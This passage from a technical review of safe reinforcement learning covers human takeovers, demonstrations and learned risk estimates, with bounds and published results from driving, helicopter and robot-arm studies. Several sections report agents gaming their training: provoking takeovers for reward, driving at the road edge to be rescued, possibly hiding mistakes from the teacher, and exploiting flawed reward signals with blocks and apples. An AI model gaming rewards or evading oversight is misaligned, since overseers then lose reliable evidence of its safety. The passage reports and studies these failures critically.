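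Unlike HG-DAgger's agent, which only imitates, the agent in expert-guided policy optimisation also learns from reward. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used a trained driving program as the teacher. The program takes over when its own probability density for the agent's chosen action is below a threshold, η. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the agent averaged almost no crashes per drive during training. When tested alone afterwards, it crashed less often than the teacher (0.56 crashes per drive against 1.26) and completed nearly as many drives (85 per cent against 86 per cent).

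Peng and colleagues also give a bound on the risk during training. If the teacher's own action is unsafe with probability at most ε in every state, the expected discounted number of failures is at most

ε/(1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)],

where K is the largest size of the set of actions the teacher accepts. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, this is 120 times the corresponding bound for the teacher driving alone.

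More seriously, the proof assumes that the density of the agent's choices never exceeds 1, which is false for a steering angle if the agent strongly favours a narrow range. Suppose one in a thousand of the teacher's choices falls in a narrow, dangerous range of angles that passes the η test. An agent that always steers within that range is unsafe at every step, and the teacher never takes over. Kosoy's method has the same weakness, since it permits anything the mentor might do.

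### How a takeover teaches without a reward

Some methods, such as *Parenting*, use human intervention only to guard against unsafe exploration. In *Parenting*, which was tested in grid worlds, the agent learns what to do from human preferences. In the later driving methods, the agent learns from the human's takeovers.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 simulation in which a person watches the agent drive and holds down a button to take over. During a takeover, the system records the state *s*, the person's action a_h and the action a_n the agent would have taken. It then trains the agent's Q-values with two corrections.

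1. For each recorded step of a takeover, it moves Q(s, a_h) towards +1 and Q(s, a_n) towards −1.
2. For every step of the drive, including those the person let pass, it moves Q(s, a) towards γ max Q(s′, a′). This is the Q-learning rule with the reward left out.

The agent takes the action with the highest value, so the first correction makes it act like the person in places where the person stepped in. The second correction carries these values back to earlier steps. Without it, the agent's success rate on new roads fell from 86 to 22 per cent.

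Peng and colleagues tried a method that seems simpler, giving a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the agent's, but the agent learned nothing useful. To learn from a reward, the algorithm needs the state that followed the action, and the agent's blocked action never happens. That leaves only the +1, which the agent earns by provoking takeovers.

The two corrections teach the robot to turn away at the edge of a staircase, but give it no reason to stay clear of the edge. Suppose a person takes over at the edge and turns the robot left. The value of "left" there moves towards +1 and the value of "forward" towards −1. The maximum is +1, so with γ = 0.9 the value of the step that brought the robot to the edge moves towards 0.9. For the same reason, Sophie's turn towards the oven was not penalised.

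### Fewer crashes, mostly from shorter training

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) describes a similar, earlier method that also penalises the agent for causing takeovers. The table combines results from this study and the one on proxy value propagation. All the teachers were people. The last column shows how often the agent later reached its destination on new roads without help. SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that learned without a teacher.

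| Method | Training steps | Steps driven by the person | Crashes in training | Crashes per 1,000 steps (calculated) | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | None | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | None | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% |
| Copilot optimisation, steering wheel | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| Copilot optimisation, keyboard | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 3.3 | 14% |
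| HG-DAgger, keyboard | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 1.1 | 5% |
| Proxy value propagation, keyboard | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |
| Person driving throughout | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | 97% |

Li and colleagues report 30 crashes, which they describe as an improvement of two orders of magnitude over reinforcement learning alone. Most of that difference comes from training for 33 times fewer steps. Per step, their agent crashed a little over a third as often as SAC. Proxy value propagation, with a person watching throughout, crashed slightly more often per step than TD3 did with nobody watching.

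Comparing average crash rates is a little unfair to the human teachers, because the unsupervised agents' averages include a long stretch of competent driving at the end. Still, the last row suggests a limit to how much a teacher can help. The person driving alone crashed 1.3 times per 1,000 steps, so taking over would probably not make the agent much safer than that. Human teaching did reduce the total number of crashes, which is what matters to a car's owner, but 30 crashes would be far too many with a real car.

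Results with people also vary a lot, with copilot optimisation succeeding 83 per cent of the time in one study and 14 per cent in the other. The different controls may explain part of the gap, and the 14 per cent figure comes from a single run. Imitation alone did badly in both studies. In the 2022 study, an agent that copied an hour of recorded driving (about 36,000 steps) completed 1 per cent of its test drives.

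### Agents that rely on rescue

An agent may do well in training only because a teacher keeps stepping in. In expert-guided policy optimisation, the agent shares the reward the teacher earns during a takeover. When the researchers removed the limit on takeovers, the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, where the teacher would take the wheel. It failed every test drive without the teacher. Li and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a human teacher.

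Both methods therefore penalise takeovers. Expert-guided policy optimisation sets a limit on takeovers per drive and raises a penalty when the agent exceeds it. Copilot optimisation penalises the agent at the first step of each takeover. Both agents learned to drive alone, and takeovers became rarer during training.

This remedy depends on a teacher who notices mistakes. An agent that is penalized for takeovers can reduce the penalty by driving better, or by making its mistakes where the teacher does not see them. The Road Runner agent received a penalty for every blocked action and ended up in the one corner where the Blocker did nothing. A falling takeover rate is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone also counts the accidents.

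### Reacting in time

Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger. Researchers cannot slow down real traffic to give a person more time to react, as they can with a computer game.

A late reaction can also teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the agent drives too fast towards a parked car and then brakes, just as the person takes over and brakes too. A fixed penalty for the takeover would punish the braking. When Li and colleagues used a fixed penalty, their agent learned to stay at the starting point and never move. Their solution was to base the penalty on how far the two actions differ:

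penalty = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the agent's action and the person's, each treated as an arrow with one component for steering and one for acceleration. If both brake in the same way, θ is close to zero and so is the penalty. This repairs the lesson, but the takeover still comes late.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to give the person more time to react. The screen shows where the car will be over the next second if the agent keeps taking its current action, with red dots if a collision lies ahead. At 30 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 8.3 metres in that second, nearly six of them before a person with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds can respond.

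When a person takes over, the method records that their action is better than the agent's, both in the current state and in the next four states it predicts the agent would have reached. If somebody turns the robot a metre before the stairs, the robot also learns to prefer turning at several points closer to the edge, without having gone there. The person might have done something else at those points, such as stopping, so these preferences are less reliable for states further ahead. In tests, success was highest with four predicted steps and fell when the researchers used many more.

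With people supervising for 10,000 steps, this agent reached 76 per cent success after 2,900 steps of human driving, while proxy value propagation reached 46 per cent after 4,900. The comparison does not include crashes during training, so it is evidence about human effort more than about safety. For real cars, Cai and colleagues propose a simpler forecast that assumes all other traffic stands still. It did almost as well in the simulator. It would predict a collision with a parked lorry but miss one with a lorry about to pull out.

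### Staying attentive

Peng and colleagues asked five students with driving licences to rate how stressful it was to supervise different agents, on a scale where 5 meant relaxed. Proxy value propagation scored 4.7, HG-DAgger 3.2 and copilot optimisation 2.3. The students complained most about agents that swerved unpredictably, so proxy value propagation doesn't randomise the agent's actions. When the researchers added randomness back in another simulator, the success rate fell from 73 to 20 per cent. Random exploration is thus dangerous in itself and also makes the agent harder to supervise.

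Each session lasted at most an hour, followed by at least three hours of rest, and Peng and colleagues assume that the person pays attention throughout. None of these driving studies measured how accident rates change after a person spends a full day watching an agent that rarely needs help.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a method that lets the person look away after supervising some drives in the usual way. A network learns a score that is low for the person's actions and high for agent actions that clearly differ from them. When the score passes a threshold, the agent calls for help. This reduced the burden of takeovers by about 40 per cent compared with ThriftyDAgger. In one case, when a car ahead turned suddenly and a person would have taken over, the learned score rose, but the uncertainty estimated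 by an ensemble of networks was low.

*UniIntervene++* uses a program that also chooses the corrective action in the person's place and keeps learning alongside the agent. Both methods have the Blocker's problem, because a person who has stopped watching cannot catch the dangers the program misses.

### Teachers who make mistakes

Peng and colleagues bound the rate of wrong actions when the teacher is imperfect. Let κ be the probability per step that the agent does something wrong and the person fails to step in, ε the probability that the person's own action is wrong, and ψ the share of steps in which the person takes over. The rate of wrong actions per step is then at most κ + εψ. If κ and ε are both 0.001 and ψ is 0.3, the bound allows 52 wrong actions in 40,000 steps, 40 of them from missed interventions. In this example, making the person more watchful would help more than improving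 their driving.

The teacher's skill also affects what the agent learns. When the researchers in the 2021 study replaced their driving program with earlier versions that completed only 60 or 30 per cent of their drives, the agent crashed more in training and earned less reward afterwards. Even a careful teacher can pass on unwanted habits. Li and colleagues found that people usually slowed the car down to rescue it, so the agent drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions.

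One approach is to learn less from what the teacher does and more from when they step in. *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The teacher's correction then doesn't have to be close to the best action, but they still have to step in at the right moments.

### A teacher that only returns the agent to safety

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) uses an automatic teacher that does not need to know how to do the task. The designer gives the teacher a list of interventions, each with a set of *trigger states* and a rule for returning the agent to a safe state. For a robot near a staircase, one intervention might return it to the corridor whenever it comes within two metres of the edge, and another only within one metre.

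The agent cannot come to harm during training if no single step can take it from outside the trigger states into a dangerous state. The one-metre strip is wide enough if the robot moves at most half a metre per step, but if the robot can skid, the trigger states must also depend on its speed.

The method also limits how often the agent may need rescuing. Suppose the designer accepts one fall in a hundred runs. The robot has to cross the strip before it can fall, so the final policy meets that standard without the teacher if it enters the strip at most once per hundred runs on average.

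The teacher must still choose which intervention to use at each stage. A wide strip may eventually keep the robot from learning a useful route. The teacher tries one sequence of interventions on an agent, sees how well that agent performs at the end, and tries an improved sequence on the next agent. Turchetta and colleagues report that, in experiments where the interventions could not guarantee complete safety, training was still three orders of magnitude safer than with existing methods.

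This removes the need for constant human attention but requires more work beforehand. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) points out that the teacher needs its own training before it can choose interventions well. The designer also has to build a reliable way to return the robot to safety, and must know enough about how the robot moves to put the trigger states in the right place.

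## Simulations in which the agent learns the dangers before it explores

Another group of methods collects the human input first, instead of having a teacher step in during exploration. The agent learns from *offline* data (recordings made earlier) or from a person's judgement of behaviour that has happened only in simulation. Ideally, it then knows the dangers before it explores on its own.

### Demonstrations in the agent's memory

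In an early and influential version, *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) sought only to speed up learning. They started from a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values with a neural network, which it trains repeatedly on samples from a memory of the agent's past steps. They put human demonstrations into this memory before the agent had played at all, and never deleted them. The agent trained on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 rounds, and then on a mixture of demonstrations and its own experience.

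Ordinary Q-learning works badly on demonstrations alone. If the teacher always takes the corridor, nothing in the recordings tells the network what stepping off the edge of the stairs is worth. The network might happen to give that step a value of 100, and Q-learning would then spread the error to the steps that lead to the edge. To prevent this, the method adds a *margin loss* for every demonstrated state:

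loss = max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_T),

where the maximum runs over all actions *a*, a_T is the teacher's action, and m(a) is 0 for the teacher's action and 0.8 for any other. If the teacher's left turn is worth 7 and the step off the edge 100, the loss is 93.8. It reaches zero only when every other action is worth 6.2 or less.

The margin loss lowers the agent's value estimates for actions the teacher did not take, whether or not they are dangerous. Standing still and falling down the stairs are both valued at least 0.8 below the teacher's choice, and the loss does not require the fall to be valued lower than standing still. The loss also applies only in states the teacher visited. The agent still took a random action 1 per cent of the time, or about 10,000 times in its first million steps.

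A person demonstrated each of 42 Atari games by playing it between three and twelve times. Over the first million steps, the agent with these demonstrations scored better than the same kind of agent without them in 41 games, and the agent without them needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent with demonstrations beat the best demonstration in 14 games, whereas pure imitation scored below the human player in every game. As with the combination lock, skipping so many bad steps could prevent accidents, but Hester and colleagues measured only game scores, not unsafe events.

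### Staying within reach of past success

*Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) uses demonstrations to limit where the agent explores. The agent keeps a *safe set* of the states from every successful run so far, including the demonstrations. It also trains five neural networks to predict the results of its actions.

1. It proposes many plans, each a fixed number of moves long (15 in the navigation tests), and simulates each plan several times, because its predictions are uncertain.
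2. It rejects a plan if too many of the simulations enter a forbidden state.
3. It also rejects a plan if any simulation ends further than a distance α from every state in the safe set.
4. It makes the first move of the best remaining plan, then plans again.

The agent can therefore leave familiar states as long as it expects to return to them by the end of its plan. After each successful run, the agent adds the states it visited to the safe set, so it can gradually move away from the teacher's route and find a better one.

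In four simulated navigation tasks, three of them with obstacles, SAVED never violated a constraint. In the task without obstacles, one set of demonstrations took about 78 steps on average, and within ten attempts the agent needed fewer than 30. Two standard algorithms given the same demonstrations also mostly kept to the constraints but made almost no progress in their first 100 attempts, so SAVED's clearest advantage over them was that it completed the task while staying safe. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the safe set, the agent succeeded much less often, especially around obstacles. Each result comes from only three runs, and the method occasionally violated constraints on a physical surgical robot.

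The distance α needs careful tuning, because the agent barely explored when α was too small and entered unsafe areas when α was too large. Tuning it by trial and error on a real robot would carry the same risk as tuning the exploration noise in PI-SRL.

SAVED also needs the user to supply a test that recognises every forbidden state, because the demonstrations teach the agent only how things move and how to get back. If the user forgets the stairwell, the safe set may not help, since it applies only to the last state of a plan. If the agent's networks were trained only on level floor, they may predict that the floor continues across the gap. A short cut over the stairwell that ends back in the corridor would then pass both the user's test and the safe-set check.

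### Learning from deliberate accidents

Much the same group next tried to have the agent learn the dangers from examples. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gave the agent two policies. The *task policy* pursues the reward and ignores safety. The *recovery policy* tries only to get the agent out of danger. A learned estimate of risk decides which of them acts:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × (expected value of Q_risk at the next step),

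where *c* is 1 if the state is already a violation and 0 otherwise. This is the chance of a future violation, with later violations counting for less. If the task policy proposes an action whose risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

In one navigation task, γ_risk was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then has a risk of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps, the risk is about 0.26, so the task policy stays in control. The same settings also allow an action with a 35 per cent chance of a collision at the next step and no danger after that, because its risk is only 0.28.

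After a recovery, the task policy trains as if the action it proposed had led to what happened next, so it learns that proposing a move into the wall only gets the agent steered away. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

The risk estimate came from accidents. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. The early data for the simulated tasks contained between 363 and 3,466 violating states, out of 8,000 to 20,000 recorded steps. People can stage such accidents with little damage in a padded room or with a slow robot arm, but not at the top of a staircase. The violation counts in the results include only violations that happened after this early data was collected.

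In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved between 2 and 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. Four of the five earlier safe methods it was compared with used the same early data and risk estimate, so the separate recovery policy probably accounts for much of the difference. In a task of pulling out one block without toppling others, the more successful of Recovery RL's two versions had the most successes and the fewest violations.

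The ratio of successes to accidents is a poor measure of safety. Thananjeyan and colleagues added 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so an agent with 99 successes and 9 accidents scores 10, the same as an agent with 9 successes and no accidents. They also tuned every method to maximise this ratio, which may explain the tolerant thresholds.

In the block task, over 95 per cent of the remaining violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control. The agent had detected the danger but couldn't escape it, perhaps because it had detected it too late. When a moving arm was added to the scene, the share for the same version fell to 27 per cent, so most violations happened without the risk estimate triggering recovery. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the risk estimate could be used to decide when to call a human supervisor instead.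 That would help when the agent detects a danger it can't escape, but not when the risk estimate misses the danger.

The early data mattered more than what the agent learned about risk later. Performance dropped sharply without the early data, but much less when the researchers stopped updating the risk estimate and recovery policy during exploration. In the block task, 1,000 recorded steps worked nearly as well as 20,000. If the smaller set had the same proportion of violations as the larger one, it contained only about 18.

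### Judging behaviour before it happens

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that teaches an agent what is unsafe without anyone having to stage accidents. It first trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour. The model then generates short imaginary runs, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A set of neural networks learns to predict these labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent acts only after that, by planning in the model with the predicted labels as its reward.

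The method searches for four kinds of imaginary run:

- runs on which the networks disagree, because a label there will teach them most;
- runs that they rate very highly, which can expose mistakes such as a high score for jumping down the stairs;
- runs that they rate very badly, which supply examples of danger;
- runs unlike any that the person has labelled before.

In a simple navigation task, the agent started near its goal during training but near a trap in the final test. Other methods, which used feedback only on behaviour in the training environment, never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

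This test favoured the method. The researchers wrote the rules of movement into the model. The program could ask about any position on the map, including those inside the trap, and a simulated user gave perfect answers. When training and testing began from the same place, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

In a car racing game, the model had to learn from images. Leaving out the badly rated runs harmed the agent most in this game, because ordinary driving produced few examples of danger. But the model learned from random driving, which can be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues reply that one model can serve many later tasks, so it doesn't have to be trained again for each one, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random driving. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) names more realistic 3D environments as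 a next step.

### A 3D test with human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, ran that test with people supplying all the data. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge, and saw only what was in front of it. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform, having been told to go everywhere and look at everything but never fall. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching clips from the learned model and drawing a curve over each to show how well the agent was doing. The curve had to drop to its lowest value as soon as the agent came close to the edge.

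| | Apples collected (of 3) | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 3 | More than 900 in training, even in the best case |
| ReQueST | 2 on average | 3 to 20 times fewer in training, all by contractors |
| Random actions | 1 on average | In about half of the test episodes |

These figures imply that the contractors fell at least about 45 times. Rahtz and colleagues say they made little effort to prevent falls, and that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. They also removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the model, collected new judgements and tested the agent again, and it was about as safe as before. This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to avoid an accident that nobody has had, at least when people can see it coming. The contractors could mark the edge as bad because the model showed the agent approaching it.

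In a second set of environments, the distance between two blocks encoded the agent's reward. The standard algorithm learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high score, and collected hardly any apples. Only ReQueST did the intended task. It touched the blocks more often than it fell in the other environments, because the blocks were hard to avoid in small arenas.

The count of unsafe events in training excludes any falls that happened while the researchers were choosing the agent's settings. They chose these by running agents in the actual test environment, because checking the learned reward against held-back judgements predicted the agent's performance poorly. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could choose settings this way in the real world. The agent was also very slow, needing about 15 minutes of computing on 50 machines to plan a 15-second episode.

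Most of the agent's mistakes came from the model of the environment. Simulated apples suddenly appeared and disappeared, and long simulated runs sometimes degraded into patches of colour. The researchers had also added a bonus for eating an apple, which the program gave whenever an apple suddenly disappeared from view. The agent sometimes collected this bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

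### Recent methods that begin with recordings

Several methods from 2026 combine these ideas. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) starts with demonstrations of the task, recoveries and failures. It uses them to train a task policy, a recovery policy and a world model (a learned simulator of the environment) before the agent practises. During practice, the world model simulates the proposed action several steps ahead, and the result determines whether the recovery policy acts. The agent can therefore use the demonstrated failures to look ahead, but someone still has to demonstrate them.

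Other recent methods produce a finished policy or planner from recordings without any exploration, so the first risk comes when somebody uses it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) learns separate estimates of reward and of future violations. It trains the agent for reward where the agent can still stay safe, and only to reduce further violations where it can't. This avoids having to choose a penalty that balances reward against violations, which Ray and colleagues had identified as a basic difficulty. The method also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, because its estimates are unreliable elsewhere.

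*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) deals with tasks in which a single safety violation ends the task. Its planner applies a learned safety constraint at every step. SAVED checks each step only against the user's list of dangers, so a learned constraint could in principle detect a stairwell that the user forgot to list, if the recordings contain enough information about it.

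### Dangers missing from the early data

Even a large set of recordings can miss a rare danger. Suppose a patch of floor makes a robot fall on 1 per cent of crossings. In 100 recorded crossings, there is a 37 per cent chance that no fall occurs, and the patch then looks like any other floor. It takes about 300 crossings to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Recordings from careful teachers are even more likely to miss the danger, because careful teachers avoid such places.

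Human judgement can fill some of these gaps, but only if the person sees the danger. If ReQueST's model shows level floor where the stairwell is, the person sees a robot crossing it safely and has no reason to object. Some dangers also give no visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a slight change in grip could break the cup. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups instead, in the hope that the model will generalize to porcelain.

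*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses learning from recordings that contain few or no safety violations. It uses a language model to describe unsafe states and a learned world model to simulate them. The general knowledge that robots shouldn't fall down stairs can then make up for a lack of recorded falls, but only if the world model can represent the stairwell and put it in the right place.

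A designer could also make the agent stay close to the recordings throughout. SAVED would then check every state of a plan against the safe set instead of only the last one. If α were smaller than the distance between the corridor and the stairs, the agent would reject the short cut even if its model predicted solid floor there. It could still find better routes, but only by extending the familiar area a little with each success, and it would need a smaller α wherever the teacher had walked closer to the edge.

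## Evidence from physical robots

A physical robot that crashes may need repairs, and so may whatever it hit, whereas a simulated car restarts almost immediately. A person often has to set up each new attempt by hand, and the robot can practise only in real time. At ten actions per second, a robot would have to move continuously for about 28 hours to take the million steps that the unsupervised simulated drivers took.

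These costs are a good reason to use a teacher, but they also make the teacher's contribution harder to measure. Engineers usually limit a robot's force, speed or reach before they let it explore, and those limits protect it with or without a teacher. Researchers also tend to report how often and how fast the robot succeeds, but say little about what it damaged while learning.

### Driving the robot before it drives itself

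Smart and Kaelbling (2002), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, taught a wheeled robot to follow a corridor and to steer around an obstacle to a goal. In the first phase, a person with a joystick or a simple hand-written program drove the robot, while a Q-learning agent updated its value estimates from the states, actions and rewards it observed. In the second phase, the agent drove and kept learning. Q-learning is *off-policy*, which means it can learn the value of good behaviour from data produced by another driver's behaviour. The driver could therefore be quite sloppy, as long as the robot reached the goal.

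The demonstrations were mainly meant to save time. The robot earned a reward only at the goal, so without demonstrations it might wander for hours before it learned anything. In a simulation without obstacles, a robot that steered at random, starting three metres from the goal, reached it within a week in only 18.7 per cent of runs. The successful runs took six and a half hours on average, longer than the real robot's battery lasted. With demonstrations, training on each task took about two hours. The trained robot performed better than any of its demonstrations and about as well as one of the researchers trying their best with the joystick.

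In the obstacle task, a collision gave a reward of −1 and ended the run, but Smart and Kaelbling report only successful runs and steps to the goal, so an unsuccessful run could have ended in a collision or narrowly missed the goal. They tested the learned policy on ten runs after every five training runs, even while the teacher was still driving in the training runs. The policy needed 15 demonstrations before it could reach the goal from any starting point, so the first 20 or so test runs must all have failed. In both tasks, performance also dropped for a while after the agent took over, probably because its driving led to situations that the teacher's had not.

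Some of the protection came from the design. The agent controlled only the steering. In the corridor, a fixed program set the speed and slowed the robot near the walls, so a steering mistake there did less harm. For situations outside its data, the agent also cautiously averaged values it had already learned instead of extending a trend. This would stop a robot from valuing an untried step off a staircase at 100, but if all the nearby experience was good, the robot would still give the step an ordinary value.

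### Aerobatics from a pilot's flights

A helicopter is a harder test because a brief mistake in the air can destroy it. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a pilot's flights to find a model of the dynamics and a reward function. Their radio-controlled helicopter was the first to autonomously complete a flip, a roll and two kinds of circling flight called funnels. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) gives the fullest account of the later work and describes a five-step method.

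1. The pilot flies for about 20 minutes, and the program fits a rough model of how the helicopter responds to the controls.
2. The pilot performs the new manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers keep roughly the best five recordings.
3. The program works out the path the pilot was aiming for, treating each recording as an imperfect and unevenly timed copy of it. It also corrects the model along that path, where the rough version could be wrong by as much as three times the acceleration of gravity.
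4. The program computes a controller that penalises departures from the path.
5. The helicopter flies the manoeuvre. If the result is not good enough, the program adds the new data to the model and repeats step 4.

The procedure follows the pattern of the algorithm for which Abbeel and Ng had proved that deliberate exploration is unnecessary. Their proof assumes that some setting of the model is exactly right. Abbeel and colleagues call this highly unlikely for a helicopter, but the procedure still worked very well. In one airshow of many manoeuvres, the average position error fell from 3.29 metres on the first autonomous flight to 1.75 metres after the program had learned from its own flying. The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

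The demonstrations also gave the helicopter a target it could physically follow. In a manoeuvre called the tic-toc, the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The researchers repeatedly failed to write a path for it by hand, but the helicopter flew the path learned from the pilot on its first attempt. Learning from demonstrations therefore reduced the number of failed attempts that could end in a crash.

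The clearest data on damage come from landings with the engine off, in which the helicopter uses the energy stored in its spinning rotor to slow its descent. None of its 25 landings caused any damage, but with so few landings the true rate of damage could still be as high as 11 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. For the aerobatic flights, the results show how closely the helicopter followed its path. Abbeel and colleagues judge the system nearly as reliable as a human pilot on most manoeuvres, based on a large number of successful flights and on simulator tests, but they do not give a failure rate.

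The researchers also avoided some danger when collecting the data. Large control movements with the engine off would slow the rotor, perhaps too much for the helicopter to recover, so the pilot made only small movements during descents with the engine off. The program learned the effects of large movements from flights with the engine running. This worked because the researchers knew which parts of the physics were the same in both conditions.

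### Practice with a person ready to take over

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had robot arms learn by trial and error on the real task, whereas the helicopter's controller came from planning in a learned model. Their system, HIL-SERL, combines demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own practice.

1. A person steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images. During practice, it gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
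2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and the recordings go into a demonstration memory.
3. The robot practises while the person watches. The person can take over at any moment with a hand-held 3D controller and then hand control back.
4. The person's corrections go into both the demonstration memory and a practice memory. The robot's own steps go only into the practice memory.
5. A learning program keeps updating the Q-values and the policy from batches drawn half from each memory, and regularly sends the new policy to the robot.

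Human steps therefore fill at least half of every batch, however much the robot has practised alone. Because the algorithm is off-policy, it can use these steps without simply copying them. If a person fits a part slowly, the agent can learn which positions lead to success and then find a quicker way through them.

Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long periods and finishing the task for the robot, especially early in training. Doing so makes the robot overestimate how good its situation was before the person stepped in. For the same reason, the simulated drivers in the previous studies could learn to rely on being rescued.

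The tasks included assembling parts of a computer, a shelf and a car dashboard, and whipping one block out of a Jenga tower. The table shows six of them. The imitation method was HG-DAgger for the first four, with a similar number of attempts and corrections. It was behaviour cloning for the last two, where live corrections were impractical, using 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Average time per task (imitation / HIL-SERL) |
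|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s / 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s / 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s / 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s / 7.2 s |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% | Not reported |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s / 3.8 s |

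Each figure comes from 100 test attempts. A hundred successes in a row show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent under the test conditions. The researchers did not vary those conditions widely or try the robots in cluttered, changing surroundings.

Demonstrations and corrections both mattered. An agent with neither never succeeded in any of the three tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, an agent succeeded 48 per cent of the time with the memory card, never with the dashboard, and every time with the pan. Corrections were therefore necessary for the dashboard but not for the pan.

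A lot of human work doesn't appear in the training times. The Jenga robot practised for 10,000 steps in 20-step episodes, so a person had to restore the scene about 500 times. The person supervising the other tasks had to watch closely as well, though only for a few hours.

### How the controller limited the force

Luo and colleagues measured success, speed and the amount of intervention, but did not count collisions, excessive forces or broken parts. They noted that training did not damage the delicate computer components, and the assembled computer started up afterwards. This is useful evidence about one task, but it doesn't show how often the arm pressed too hard without breaking anything.

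Much of the protection came from the controller that moved the arm. In tasks with contact, the learned policy chose a target position ten times a second, and the controller pulled the arm towards it like a damped spring:

force ≈ k_p × e + k_d × (rate of change of e),

where *e* is the distance between the arm and its target, k_p is the stiffness of the spring and k_d is the damping. Suppose the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the policy chooses a target 10 centimetres below a hard table. The spring would press down with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. The controller prevents this by treating *e* as no larger than a limit Δ. With Δ set to 1 centimetre, the spring presses with at most 10 newtons, whatever target the agent chooses. A softer spring would also reduce the force, but it would make the arm less accurate.

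The complete limit is k_p × Δ + 2 × k_d × Δ × f, where f is the controller's frequency. The second term covers the damping force in the extreme case where *e* swings from one of its limits to the other in a single cycle. The controller ran 1,000 times a second, so it could adjust the force about 700 times before a person with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds began to respond.

Luo and colleagues say that the controller has to be safe enough for the agent to explore with random actions, so they did not rely on the person to prevent every hard contact. In the Jenga and pan tasks, the agent commanded forces directly, so this limit on *e* did not apply, and live corrections were also impractical. Mistakes in those tasks were unlikely to do anything worse than topple the tower or drop an object.

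### Treating the intervention as the reward

HIL-SERL needs a classifier to detect success. *RLIF* (2023), by some of the same researchers, instead derives the reward from the expert's decision to step in. Its agent learns from both its own actions and the expert's, using the same off-policy algorithm as HIL-SERL.

If each human takeover gives the agent a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0, the agent's best policy is the one that leads to the fewest takeovers, with later ones counting for less. If a person always takes over when a robot comes within a metre of the stairs, the robot learns to stay at least a metre away without ever falling. A more cautious person who takes over at two metres teaches it to stay at least two metres away.

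This reward alone doesn't distinguish a takeover that prevents a fall from one that helps a slow robot along. The person has to intervene for both reasons, because a robot that stood still would get a perfect score if the person stepped in only to prevent accidents.

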